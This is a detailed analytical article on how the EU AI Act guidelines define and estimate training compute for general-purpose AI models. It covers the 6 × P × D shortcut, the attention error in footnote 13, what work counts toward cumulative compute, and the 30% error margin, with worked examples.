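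Llama 3.1 405B is far above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP on either figure, so an error of 6% makes no difference. The same error could put a smaller model on the wrong side of the threshold. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and attention would have to add only a little over 4% to take it past the threshold.

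### The test in footnote 13

The Commission tries to exclude cases where attention adds significant compute by limiting the shortcut to "large" models. In footnote 13 of the guidelines, it calls a dense transformer large if its parameter count is "significantly larger" than the context length divided by twelve, which the Commission says ensures that the context-dependent compute is negligible.

The April 2025 draft contained the same test and cited Kaplan and colleagues for it, but their condition is about the model's width, not its number of parameters. They say that attention takes a relatively small share of the compute when the width is greater than one twelfth of the context length, which fits the ratio above. The most likely explanation is that somebody at the Commission took their symbol for the width, d_model, to mean the size of the model.

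The mistake makes the test almost impossible to fail. Suppose a provider trains the model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 on texts of 131,072 tokens. One twelfth of that length is 10,923.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 13 | 1.5 billion parameters against 10,923 | Passes by a factor of about 135,000 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Width of 1,600 against 10,923 | Fails |

In this example, attention takes almost seven times as many operations as the work with parameters. The true training compute is therefore nearly eight times the shortcut's estimate, even though the model is "large" according to the footnote.

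For the number of parameters to equal one twelfth of the context length, each text would have to be about 18 billion tokens long, more than three quarters of the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used. "Significantly larger" makes the test somewhat stricter, but even if it meant a hundred times larger, the model would pass with texts of up to about 177 million tokens.

Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" wouldn't be enough to fix the footnote. When the width is one twelfth of the context length, attention takes as many operations as the parameters do, so the shortcut gives half the true figure. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because most of their models were much wider than one twelfth of the context length.

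Attention adds less than 30% only if the context is shorter than 3.6 times the width. For a transformer of standard proportions with DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, the limit would be about 26,000 tokens. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a context window of 128,000 tokens for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, but that is the longest text the model can handle, and the texts used in training may be much shorter on average.

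A provider that passes the test in footnote 13 should therefore still compare its model's context length with the model's width. The Commission says only that the shortcut "may" approximate the training compute of some models, and the provider still has to judge whether its estimate is accurate to within 30%. If the texts are long, the provider can multiply the shortcut's result by 1 + context length ÷ (12 × width). If the model's proportions are unusual, it can instead count the operations in its own design. If the context length changes during training, it should do the calculation separately for each phase.

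### When the method is useful

The architecture-based method is particularly convenient before training starts, because the provider has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of data, and it doesn't need to forecast how well its chips will run. The estimate is accurate only if the provider follows its plan. For example, if it extends training from 15 trillion tokens to 18 trillion, training compute rises by a fifth.

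The method can also separate different kinds of work that happen at the same time. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI made by further training Llama 3.1 405B. In one phase, AllenAI trained the model to prefer useful answers to less useful ones, using an unchanging copy of it for comparison. The model in training took six FLOP per parameter for each token, and the copy, which did only forward passes, took two. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the phase took (6 + 2) × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^8, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

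If both copies had shared the same chips, the hardware-based method could have given only their combined total. The architecture-based method lets the provider leave out any part that the Commission doesn't require it to count. The provider also doesn't have to subtract forward passes that were repeated to save memory, because the six operations per parameter don't include them. But it does have to add work that isn't in D, such as generating text for the model's own training in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

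This makes the method more demanding when training has many phases. Erben and colleagues note that someone has to understand each phase completely to check the final formula. Software called a FLOP profiler can work out from a given design which parameters the model uses and how often, but it can't detect a phase that the provider forgot to list. Chip records can reveal such an omission, which is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates and doing a more detailed calculation if they differ significantly.

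The biggest practical obstacle is that some developers keep the inputs secret. The shortcut requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and an allowance for attention also requires the model's width and the length of the texts. Anyone can estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute because DeepSeek published these figures. If a developer keeps them secret, a company that wants to modify the model or buy text it generated has to guess them, and confusing active with total parameters can make the estimate many times too high.

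## Which computation must the estimate include?

Both methods can measure any work a provider runs on its chips, but the annex has separate rules on which work to include in the total. Besides training the final model, a provider may try out ideas on small models, generate text to train on, test the results and train other models to help with the main one. For a model near a threshold, the rules on what to count can matter more than the choice of method.

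### Two definitions

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which in practice means the forward and backward passes on the training data. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative training compute, which also includes compute used for work that feeds into training, such as generating data.

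The Commission also requires providers to use cumulative training compute when determining whether a model carries systemic risk. Otherwise, a provider would have to know whether its model carries systemic risk before it could calculate the number used to decide this. A provider therefore always uses cumulative training compute when comparing its model with 10^25 FLOP, and the narrower definition when comparing a smaller model with 10^23 FLOP.

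The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a provider trains a dense model with 5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by its own 100-billion-parameter model. Training takes 6 × 5 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the trillion tokens requires only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative total is 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the provider compares only the 9 × 10^22 with the threshold for general-purpose models, and the 5-billion-parameter model falls just below it.

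The definitions also affect companies that modify other companies' models, because a modifier becomes a provider once it uses a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in parameter updates and 3 × 10^24 in data generation, counting both gives a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That total puts the model in the systemic-risk class and raises the modifier's threshold from 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

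### The general rule

The broader definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act. Under it, cumulative compute includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the first and usually largest phase, on a broad range of data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour).

As a general rule, the European Commission tells providers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts. The Commission considers a complete list of what to count impossible because training methods are so varied and change so fast.

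The recital refers to the provider's intent, but the Commission's rule depends on what the computation contributed. For example, a provider that fine-tunes its model to refuse dangerous requests may not intend to make it more capable, but the fine-tuning still counts under the Commission's rule because it updates the parameters. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting such safety techniques because they can also improve capabilities and are hard to separate from other training.

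The recital's words "prior to deployment" are harder to reconcile with the guidelines. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training, including after release, as development of the same model, and tells the provider to keep tracking compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training. The recital's wording allows this if each update counts as a new deployment, but the Commission doesn't say whether it does.

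Answering users' questions takes computation but doesn't train the model. In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission expressly excluded from the estimate methods that improve a model only while people are using it, such as scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out tasks).

The final annex gives these examples of what to count and what to leave out:

| Computation | Include it? | The Commission's reason |
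|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Yes, including discarded data | The provider needed the discarded data to select the rest |
| Training models whose parameters the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No | They only diagnose the model |
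| Research and failed experiments | No | They help only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Training a model that the new one learns to imitate | No | None given |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

The Commission says the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in a legal update from that month. This is more likely a mistake than a sign of a new version, because the guidelines were originally published exactly a year earlier.

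Exploratory and failed experiments mostly stay out of the total. The European Commission's examples are research projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed attempts to generate synthetic data, where the provider discards the results. Erben and colleagues also leave out abandoned runs, which they see as advancing the field more than any one model. The April 2025 draft went by timing instead, and left out everything before the large pre-training run, including small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings). The final wording is less clear about automated searches. If software tries a thousand settings and passes the best one straight to the main run, the search has contributed to the model's capabilities, even though no person has learnt anything from it. The general rule suggests counting it.

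Providers can exclude the compute used for evaluations only if the work is "purely diagnostic". If testers use a model to write attacks and the provider later trains on them, the attacks become synthetic data, and the provider should count the compute used to generate them. It can still exclude the compute used for the rest of the testing.

### Synthetic data

In the European Commission's example of the rule on discarded data, a provider generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 for training. The provider must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it couldn't have found the best 10 without generating the others.

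This can make generation use more computation than training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 100 samples of 1,000 tokens each and is then trained on 10 of them. Generating the 100 samples takes 100,000 × 2 × 10^11, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Training on the 10 selected samples takes 10,000 × 6 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^15 FLOP. Generation accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The two would be equal if the provider kept a third of the samples.

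If the provider keeps none of the 100 samples and gives up on the idea, the work is a failed experiment and the provider counts none of its compute. The annex doesn't cover the case in between, where a provider rejects nine batches and keeps the tenth. If the provider generated all ten in the same way and chose the best, the batches look like the 100 samples. If it changed its technique after each failure, the first nine look more like experiments.

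A provider that buys its data may not know how much the seller discarded. Generating one trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the seller kept only one answer in ten, producing a dataset of that size takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission recognised this problem in its April 2025 draft and allowed "reasonable estimates" when precise information was impractical to obtain. The annex no longer has this passage, but the final guidelines still let providers use approximations where they lack precise information, as long as they describe the approximations.

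The exemption for public data saves providers from guessing which web pages a model wrote. It also lets a provider lower its total by publishing a dataset it generated. Few providers are likely to publish a dataset just for this reason, because competitors would get the data too, but it could be worthwhile for one slightly above the threshold. The Commission doesn't say whether the data must be public before training starts, or whether data counts as public if people have to register to see it.

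Erben and colleagues would go further and leave out all reusable synthetic data, whether or not it is public. They argue that such data resembles text written by humans, because any developer can train on it, and that an auditor would struggle to work out which model had generated it. For doubtful cases they propose two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
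- Does it create inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts. A fixed set of worked mathematics problems fails both tests, so the compute that generated it would not count. The games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself pass the second test, because the program chose its moves with the model it was training. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Leaving out the search would have made the estimate more than 500 times too low.

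The Commission could hardly have adopted the full exemption that Erben and colleagues proposed, because recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, as they acknowledge.

### Merged and inherited parameters

Developers can merge trained models without training them again. The simplest method is to average the parameters of two models with the same design, which takes very few operations. The European Commission requires providers to count the compute used to train the parameters they combine. If a provider averages two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's cumulative training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

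The two models often share an ancestor. For example, a provider might pre-train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, make two copies, train each with another 10^24 FLOP and then average them. Adding up all the compute used to produce each copy gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but this counts the pre-training twice. The chips performed only 7 × 10^24 operations. The annex doesn't mention shared ancestors, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared part once, which is surely right for a measure of computation.

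Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about models that a developer builds from existing ones in other ways, such as by using them as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because they think the combination mostly uses capabilities that its parts already had. The April 2025 draft named mixture-of-experts models in its rule on combined models. The final text doesn't name them, but its reference to "integrating pre-existing model weights" (parameters) still covers them. None of this affects a mixture-of-experts model whose experts a provider trains together from the start.

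The argument for counting only the largest model is that combining ten similar models is unlikely to produce one ten times as capable as each of them, so adding up their compute may make the result look more advanced than it is. But counting only the largest would let a provider split its training into many runs below the threshold and combine the results. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could help developers hide compute in this way, although they had no evidence that anyone did so. The Commission's rule prevents this by adding up the compute of the combined models. If the total overstates what the resulting model can do, the provider can contest the classification.

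The same rule applies when a provider starts from the parameters of a single existing model. If the older model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the provider trains it for another 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't say what to do when a provider reuses only a small part of the older model, such as its vocabulary table. Counting all 4 × 10^24 FLOP would be the cautious choice, but it would greatly overstate what the new model inherited.

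### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing, usually larger model (the teacher). The student can train on text generated by the teacher. Alternatively, the teacher can process the training data alongside the student and calculate the probability of each possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The probabilities give the student more information than the correct token alone.

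The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model from the estimate for its student. It gives no reason, but Erben and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably measure how much of the compute behind one model carries over into the quality of another. The exclusion means that a student can acquire much of the ability of a teacher far above 10^25 FLOP while staying below the threshold itself. The Commission would then have to designate the student individually if it thought the model belonged in the systemic-risk class.

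The annex doesn't say whether to count the compute used to run the teacher while the student trains. When the teacher writes private text for the student, the rule on synthetic data clearly applies. When the teacher only supplies probabilities, the answer depends on whether those count as synthetic data, or on the general rule. The amounts can be large:

| Work | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
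| Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Running a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on the same tokens | 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Counting the teacher's forward passes moves the student from below the threshold to well above it. The better reading of the annex is that they count, because they contribute to the student's capabilities and the Commission excludes only the teacher's training. It would also be odd to count the teacher's compute for generating text but not for producing probabilities, from which the student learns more per token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute for running a teacher but not for training it.

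The European Commission excludes the compute for training reward models, which score a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and value functions, which predict the score an answer will get. It again doesn't mention the compute for running them, but the general rule suggests including that too.

The exclusions apply even if the teacher or helper "coincides with the concerned model", a phrase that is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it would let a provider that uses a model as its own teacher leave out all of the model's pre-training compute. The Commission can't have meant this, because compute that directly contributes to the model's parameter updates must always be included. A more realistic problem is a value function that is an extra output of the model being trained, so that one backward pass improves both. The provider should count those passes because they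 update the model's own parameters.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most important case where several of these rules apply at once. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or reward model scores them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers use it to improve models' step-by-step reasoning.

The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule safely implies that the compute counts. Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, and all compute used to do that counts. The answers the model writes are synthetic data, usually private, so the compute used to generate them counts too. The European Commission's April 2025 draft listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training. The final text also excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions, which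 are tools of reinforcement learning. That exclusion makes sense only if the rest of the process counts.

The 6 × P × D shortcut covers training on these answers, but not the forward passes used to generate them or the reward model's forward passes used to score them. The provider has to add both sets of passes at two FLOP per active parameter for each token.

Suppose a provider pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 4 trillion tokens and trains on each once.

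| Phase | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Generating answers | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training on the answers | 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP |

A provider that counts only pre-training will conclude that its model is 16% below the systemic-risk threshold, when it is 16% above. If the provider adds the 4 trillion tokens to D but omits the compute the model used to generate them, it gets 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is too low but still above the threshold, so the classification is the same whether or not generation is counted.

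Other versions of the same run give quite different totals. If the provider generates 4 trillion tokens but trains on only the best quarter, the total falls to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trains on all 4 trillion twice, the total rises to 1.4 × 10^25. A provider therefore needs to know how many tokens the model generated and how many times it was trained on them. Long prompts also add to the total, because the model has to read them before it can answer.

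Counting the reward model's computation can also determine whether a model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the model generates 1.8 trillion tokens and trains on all of them once, for a total of 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP. A reward model of the same size that reads every answer adds 2 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^12, or 0.36 × 10^24 FLOP, and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The annex does not say whether to include this computation. If a program checked whether mathematical answers were correct instead, it would add almost nothing.

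A provider can also measure the compute used for reinforcement learning from its chip records, particularly if it generates the answers on one group of chips and trains on another. It should use a separate utilisation figure for each group, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text one token at a time than when training.

### How much compute comes after pre-training?

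In April 2025 the European Commission wrote that pre-training still accounted for the "vast majority" of cumulative training compute in the most advanced models. It therefore planned to ask providers to estimate only their pre-training compute in advance and track the rest as they went. In July it instead asked them to estimate the cumulative total in advance.

The earlier assumption fits older models well. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on example answers. They assume about 144 million samples of 1,000 tokens each, which gives 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the compute for pre-training. They call this an educated guess because they had to assume the number of samples in each training step.

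DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, already departed from this pattern. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of its compute went to post-training (all training after pre-training), which in this case improved the model's reasoning. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP make up the other 80%, post-training took about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They add that they would probably not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

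The 20% figure comes from one model, so it can't establish a typical share. It also covers all post-training, which makes it an upper limit for reinforcement learning alone. Erben and colleagues also name OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of reasoning models, but say that only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. In the worked example, reinforcement learning takes 28% of the total, a somewhat larger share than DeepSeek-R1's.

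A post-training share of even 20% is enough to change how a provider should plan. A model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training if post-training takes 1% of the total, 8 × 10^24 if it takes 20%, and 5 × 10^24 if it takes half. A provider that sets its pre-training budget before deciding on reinforcement learning may find that it has already used most of the compute available below the threshold.

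The growth of post-training also weakens the case for one simplification that Erben and colleagues propose. To save work, providers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. If the model in the example generated and trained on 2.2 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, reinforcement learning would take 1.76 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 17% of the total. The provider could leave it out and report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission didn't adopt this exemption, so reinforcement learning counts no matter how small its share is.

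## What does the 30% error margin allow?

Some of the work that counts towards training compute is hard to measure. A provider may not know how many samples a data seller discarded, and before training it can only guess how much reinforcement learning the model will need. The European Commission's annex therefore lets a provider use any method if the estimate is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate".

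### Any method

The hardware-based and architecture-based methods are optional. The annex introduces them as two widely used approaches that providers "may" use. The European Commission's April 2025 draft was narrower, offering providers only these two methods to choose from.

A provider can now combine methods, for example by using chip records for pre-training and token counts for text it bought from another company. It can also calculate the total both ways and report an average. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, which for two estimates is twice their product divided by their sum. If one method gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 6 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 4.8 × 10^24, while the ordinary average is 5 × 10^24. The harmonic mean is an odd choice because it is never above the ordinary average, and Erben and colleagues prefer to overestimate elsewhere.

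The provider may choose how to estimate the total, but any method must count all operations equally, regardless of precision, and follow the Commission's rules on what to include.

### A margin around the estimate

Let E be the estimate that the provider reports and T the true training compute. The difference between them may be at most 30% of E, so:

0.7 × E ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × E

If a provider reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value has to be between 3.5 × 10^24 and 6.5 × 10^24. Rearranging the formula gives the range of acceptable estimates for a given true value. The right-hand side requires E to be at least T ÷ 1.3, and the left-hand side requires it to be at most T ÷ 0.7:

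0.77 × T ≤ E ≤ 1.43 × T

The range would be different if the Commission had set the margin at 30% of the true value:

| | 30% of the estimate (the annex) | 30% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| True values allowed if the estimate is 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 to 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Estimates allowed if the true value is 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 to 7.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Largest underestimate | 23% of the true value | 30% |
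| Largest overestimate | 43% of the true value | 30% |

The annex is stricter about underestimates and more lenient about overestimates. This suits a law with a compute threshold, because an estimate that is too low can keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. Setting the range around the estimate is also more practical, because a provider knows its own estimate. The Commission doesn't say whether it chose the wording for either reason.

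In an earlier example, a provider trained on A100s and then on H100s, and averaged their peak speeds as the annex instructs. Its estimate was 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true value was 5.2 × 10^24. The estimate is more than a third too high, but it is within the margin because the true value is 27% below the reported one. An estimate a third too low would be outside the margin, because the true value would be 50% above the reported one.

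The margin also limits how comparable the reported figures are. Two companies that trained identical models could report figures that differ by a factor of 1.86 (1.43 ÷ 0.77), and both figures would still be within the margin.

In practice a provider doesn't know T, but it may be able to give a lowest and a highest plausible value. Its estimate then has to be at least the highest value divided by 1.3 and at most the lowest value divided by 0.7:

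| Plausible range (10^24 FLOP) | Estimates that are within 30% of every value in the range |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 4.6 to 5.7 |
| 4 to 7 | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| 4 to 8 | None |

If the highest plausible value is more than 1.86 times the lowest, no estimate has every plausible value within its 30% margin, and the provider needs better information. If any estimate does, the midpoint of the range does too, so the midpoint is the natural figure to report.

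### How errors combine

The word "overall" means that the margin applies to the total and not to each part of it. Suppose a provider's training runs took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which it knows to within 10%. Generating synthetic data took another 10^24, but the provider knows this figure only to within 100%, so the true amount could be anything from zero to 2 × 10^24. In the worst case, the errors are 0.8 × 10^24 and 10^24. Together they come to 1.8 × 10^24, or 20% of the 9 × 10^24 that the provider reports, so the estimate is accurate enough. (The top of the range is above 10^25 FLOP, which is a separate problem for the provider.)

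The worst case assumes that both errors are in the same direction. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel out, and the usual statistical method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a combined error of about 1.3 × 10^24, or 14%. The Commission doesn't say which calculation to use. Adding the errors is safer, because they often have a common cause. For example, a provider that uses the wrong parameter count for its model will either overestimate or underestimate the compute for both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

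If a provider knows most of its compute to within 10% and the rest only to within 100%, the rest can make up at most 22% of the total before the worst-case error exceeds 30%. Post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, so if it were the uncertain part, the worst-case error would be 28%. If post-training took half of the total, the error could reach 55%. The margin therefore becomes harder to meet as post-training's share grows, unless providers measure it better.

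The estimate for a small item can be off by much more than 100% and still leave the total within the margin. Suppose a provider knows that its own training took exactly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it also bought the trillion tokens of generated text from the earlier example. If it assumes that the seller discarded nothing, the text adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 6.2 × 10^24. If the seller actually kept only one answer in ten, the text took ten times as much compute as estimated, and the true total is 8 × 10^24. That is 29% above the reported total, just within the margin.

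Errors in inputs that the provider multiplies together also multiply. Suppose a provider makes an architecture-based estimate before training, then trains on 18 trillion tokens instead of the planned 15 trillion, which adds 20%. Attention, which the shortcut ignores, adds 6%, and unplanned post-training adds 5%. The true value is 1.2 × 1.06 × 1.05 = 1.34 times the estimate, which is outside the 30% margin. With only two of these errors, the estimate would still have been within it.

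The one-third test for companies that modify other companies' models compares two estimates. If each can be off by up to 30%, the true ratio can be anything from 0.54 to 1.86 times the reported one. A modifier that estimates its own compute at a quarter of the original's could have used 46%, which is more than a third. To be sure of staying below a third, it would have to keep the reported ratio below about 18%.

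### Which inputs use up the margin?

Utilisation is usually the main uncertainty in the hardware-based method. Training compute is proportional to utilisation, so the 50% that the European Commission assumes in its examples is accurate enough only if real utilisation is between 35% and 65%.

| Assumed utilisation | Real utilisation must be between |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21% and 39% |
| 40% | 28% and 52% |
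| 50% | 35% and 65% |

These ranges apply only if nothing else in the estimate is wrong. If the provider's chip-hours could also be wrong by 10% in either direction, the range for an assumed utilization of 50% narrows to between 39% and 59%.

Assuming 50% utilisation puts the estimate outside the 30% margin if the actual figure is in the lower part of the typical range of 20% to 60%. No other single figure works for the whole range either, because 60% is three times 20%. A provider that hasn't measured its utilisation therefore needs a reason to think its run falls in a narrower band, such as measurements from an earlier run on the same cluster.

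The 30% margin is too small to cover the error from using a peak speed that is for the wrong number format or assumes sparsity. If a provider combines such a figure with a correct utilisation, its estimate will be about half or double the true value.

In the architecture-based method, most of the error comes from computation that the shortcut omits, because a provider knows the number of parameters and tokens almost exactly after training. If the training texts are long, omitting attention can use up the whole margin, leaving no room for errors in estimating the compute used for reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

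### What does "best judgement" leave open?

The rule depends on the provider's judgment, so an estimate that later turns out to be 40% too low doesn't by itself show that the provider broke the rule. The provider may have had good grounds for its figure at the time. But the Commission doesn't say how sure the provider has to be.

The difference can be large. If a provider's possible errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that its estimate is within the margin depends on the typical size of the error, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation:

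| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the true value is within 30% of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 95% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 45% | 50% |

A provider in any of the first three rows could reasonably say that its estimate is probably accurate to within 30%. Scientists normally report a margin of error with a confidence level, often 95%, and only the provider in the first row reaches that level.

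The rule also doesn't expressly forbid errors that all run in one direction. Suppose a provider believes that its model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is sure that the true value is within 10% of this, between 5.4 × 10^24 and 6.6 × 10^24. It could report any figure from 5.1 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^24 and still judge it accurate to within 30%. If it knew that the true value was exactly 6 × 10^24, it could report as little as 4.6 × 10^24. On this reading, a provider that knows its training compute more precisely can report a figure further from what it believes.

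The Commission could reply that an estimate is by definition what the provider thinks the value is, so a figure the provider has deliberately lowered isn't an estimate. That is the more natural reading, and it fits the Commission's explanation that the margin exists because precise estimates are hard to get. But the wording ties "best judgement" to whether the figure is accurate enough, and a provider could argue that it only requires that much accuracy.

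Read literally, the margin would also let providers leave out some of their training compute. If reinforcement learning takes 17% of the cumulative total and the provider omits it, the true value is about 20% above the reported one, which is within the margin. Providers could ignore any work that makes up less than 23% of the total, as long as the rest of the estimate is exact. This would be slightly more generous than the 20% exemption that Erben and colleagues proposed and the Commission didn't adopt, and it would make much of the annex's guidance on what to include pointless. A provider should use the margin for what it can't measure well, and make at least a rough estimate of everything else that counts.

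The annex also does not say that providers must use the more accurate method. A provider with detailed chip records that are accurate to within 5% could ignore them and use a formula that is accurate to within 25%. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to require estimates by both methods, which would have exposed such a choice. The Commission asks for one estimate, but it expects the provider to document its assumptions and the uncertainties.

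### From 5% to 30%

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed a different rule. An approximation, such as leaving out a minor step of the calculation, would have been presumed valid if it changed the final result by less than 5%. The rule didn't forbid larger approximations or limit the total error. If a provider had used six approximations, each lowering the result by 4%, its estimate would have been 22% too low, and the Commission didn't say in the draft whether the presumption would still apply.

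The final rule limits the sum of all errors, so it is not simply six times as lenient as the draft. But it gives providers much more room when a single input is uncertain. If an assumed utilisation of 50% counted as an approximation under the draft, the presumption would have covered it only when real utilisation was between about 47.5% and 52.5%.

A 5% margin was tight even by the Commission's own examples. In the draft, it estimated the training compute of one language model by both methods and got 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. It treated the second result as confirming the first, though they are 6% to 7% apart. In July, when it changed the assumed utilisation for the image generator from 56% to 50%, the compute estimate fell by 11%.

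Erben and colleagues also suggest "an allowed margin of error" as one way to balance accuracy against practicality, but they don't propose a figure. They stress that neither method gives the correct amount, because the chips' driver settings, the way a compiler translates the training program into instructions, and the instructions available on the chip can all affect the count.

It isn't clear who, if anyone, objected to the 5% in the consultation, but several respondents complained that compute is hard to measure. An unnamed industry respondent, whose response *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* is in the German parliament's lobby register, noted that no standard method exists and asked the Commission to let companies rely on "robust estimation methods" if they could explain their calculations. The respondent also wanted to exclude the compute for synthetic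 data from the total, because a company can't isolate the compute used to generate only the data that ends up in training.

AFME (2025), a trade body for banks and other financial firms, wrote in its *Consultation Response* that companies can estimate compute but can't always measure it precisely. It thought chip makers and cloud companies might have to change their terms of service to supply the data, as they had for carbon emissions. Neither AFME nor the unnamed respondent mentioned the 5% presumption.

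FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute for scientific information, argued in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) that the usual formula can be inaccurate because it is unclear how far preparatory steps such as distillation count. It also found that outsiders can usually look up a model's parameter count but have more trouble finding the number of training tokens. It calculated that a model with 8 billion parameters would need at least 400 billion tokens to reach the draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but 6 × P × D gives about 210 billion, so its own example contains a larger error than either rule would tolerate.

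BSA (2025), which represents business software companies, thought that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the Act covers. A wider margin for estimates doesn't address this objection, because it doesn't change the threshold.

The final rule gives the unnamed industry respondent much of the flexibility it asked for, since providers may use any method but must document their assumptions. However, the Commission kept non-public synthetic data in the total. It hasn't said which responses persuaded it to change the rule.

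The European Commission's only stated reason for the margin is that providers may find it difficult to estimate cumulative training compute precisely, for example before training is complete. This reason fits the Commission's decision in July to ask for the cumulative total in advance, since that total includes phases the provider may not yet have planned in detail.

That reason for having a margin does not explain why it is 30%. With a 20% margin, an assumed utilisation of 50% would be accurate enough only if the real figure were between 40% and 60%. Many providers could probably still meet that margin once training was complete. Neither the guidelines nor the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains why the margin was set at 30%, and no other public explanation is known.

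## Do real estimates agree to within 30%?

Nobody measures training compute directly, so an estimate can't be checked against the true figure. The closest substitute is to estimate the same training run by both methods and compare the results. Agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is right, since a provider may forget the same phase of training in both. But a large gap shows that at least one estimate is wrong, or that they measure different things.

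Under the Commission's margin, a provider that overestimates may report up to 1.43 times the true value, but if it underestimates, the true value may be at most 1.3 times the reported one.

### Twenty-three pairs of estimates

The best published comparison covers 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on how developers train AI models. Erben and colleagues found that the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They concluded that the methods give similar results when developers disclose the necessary details.

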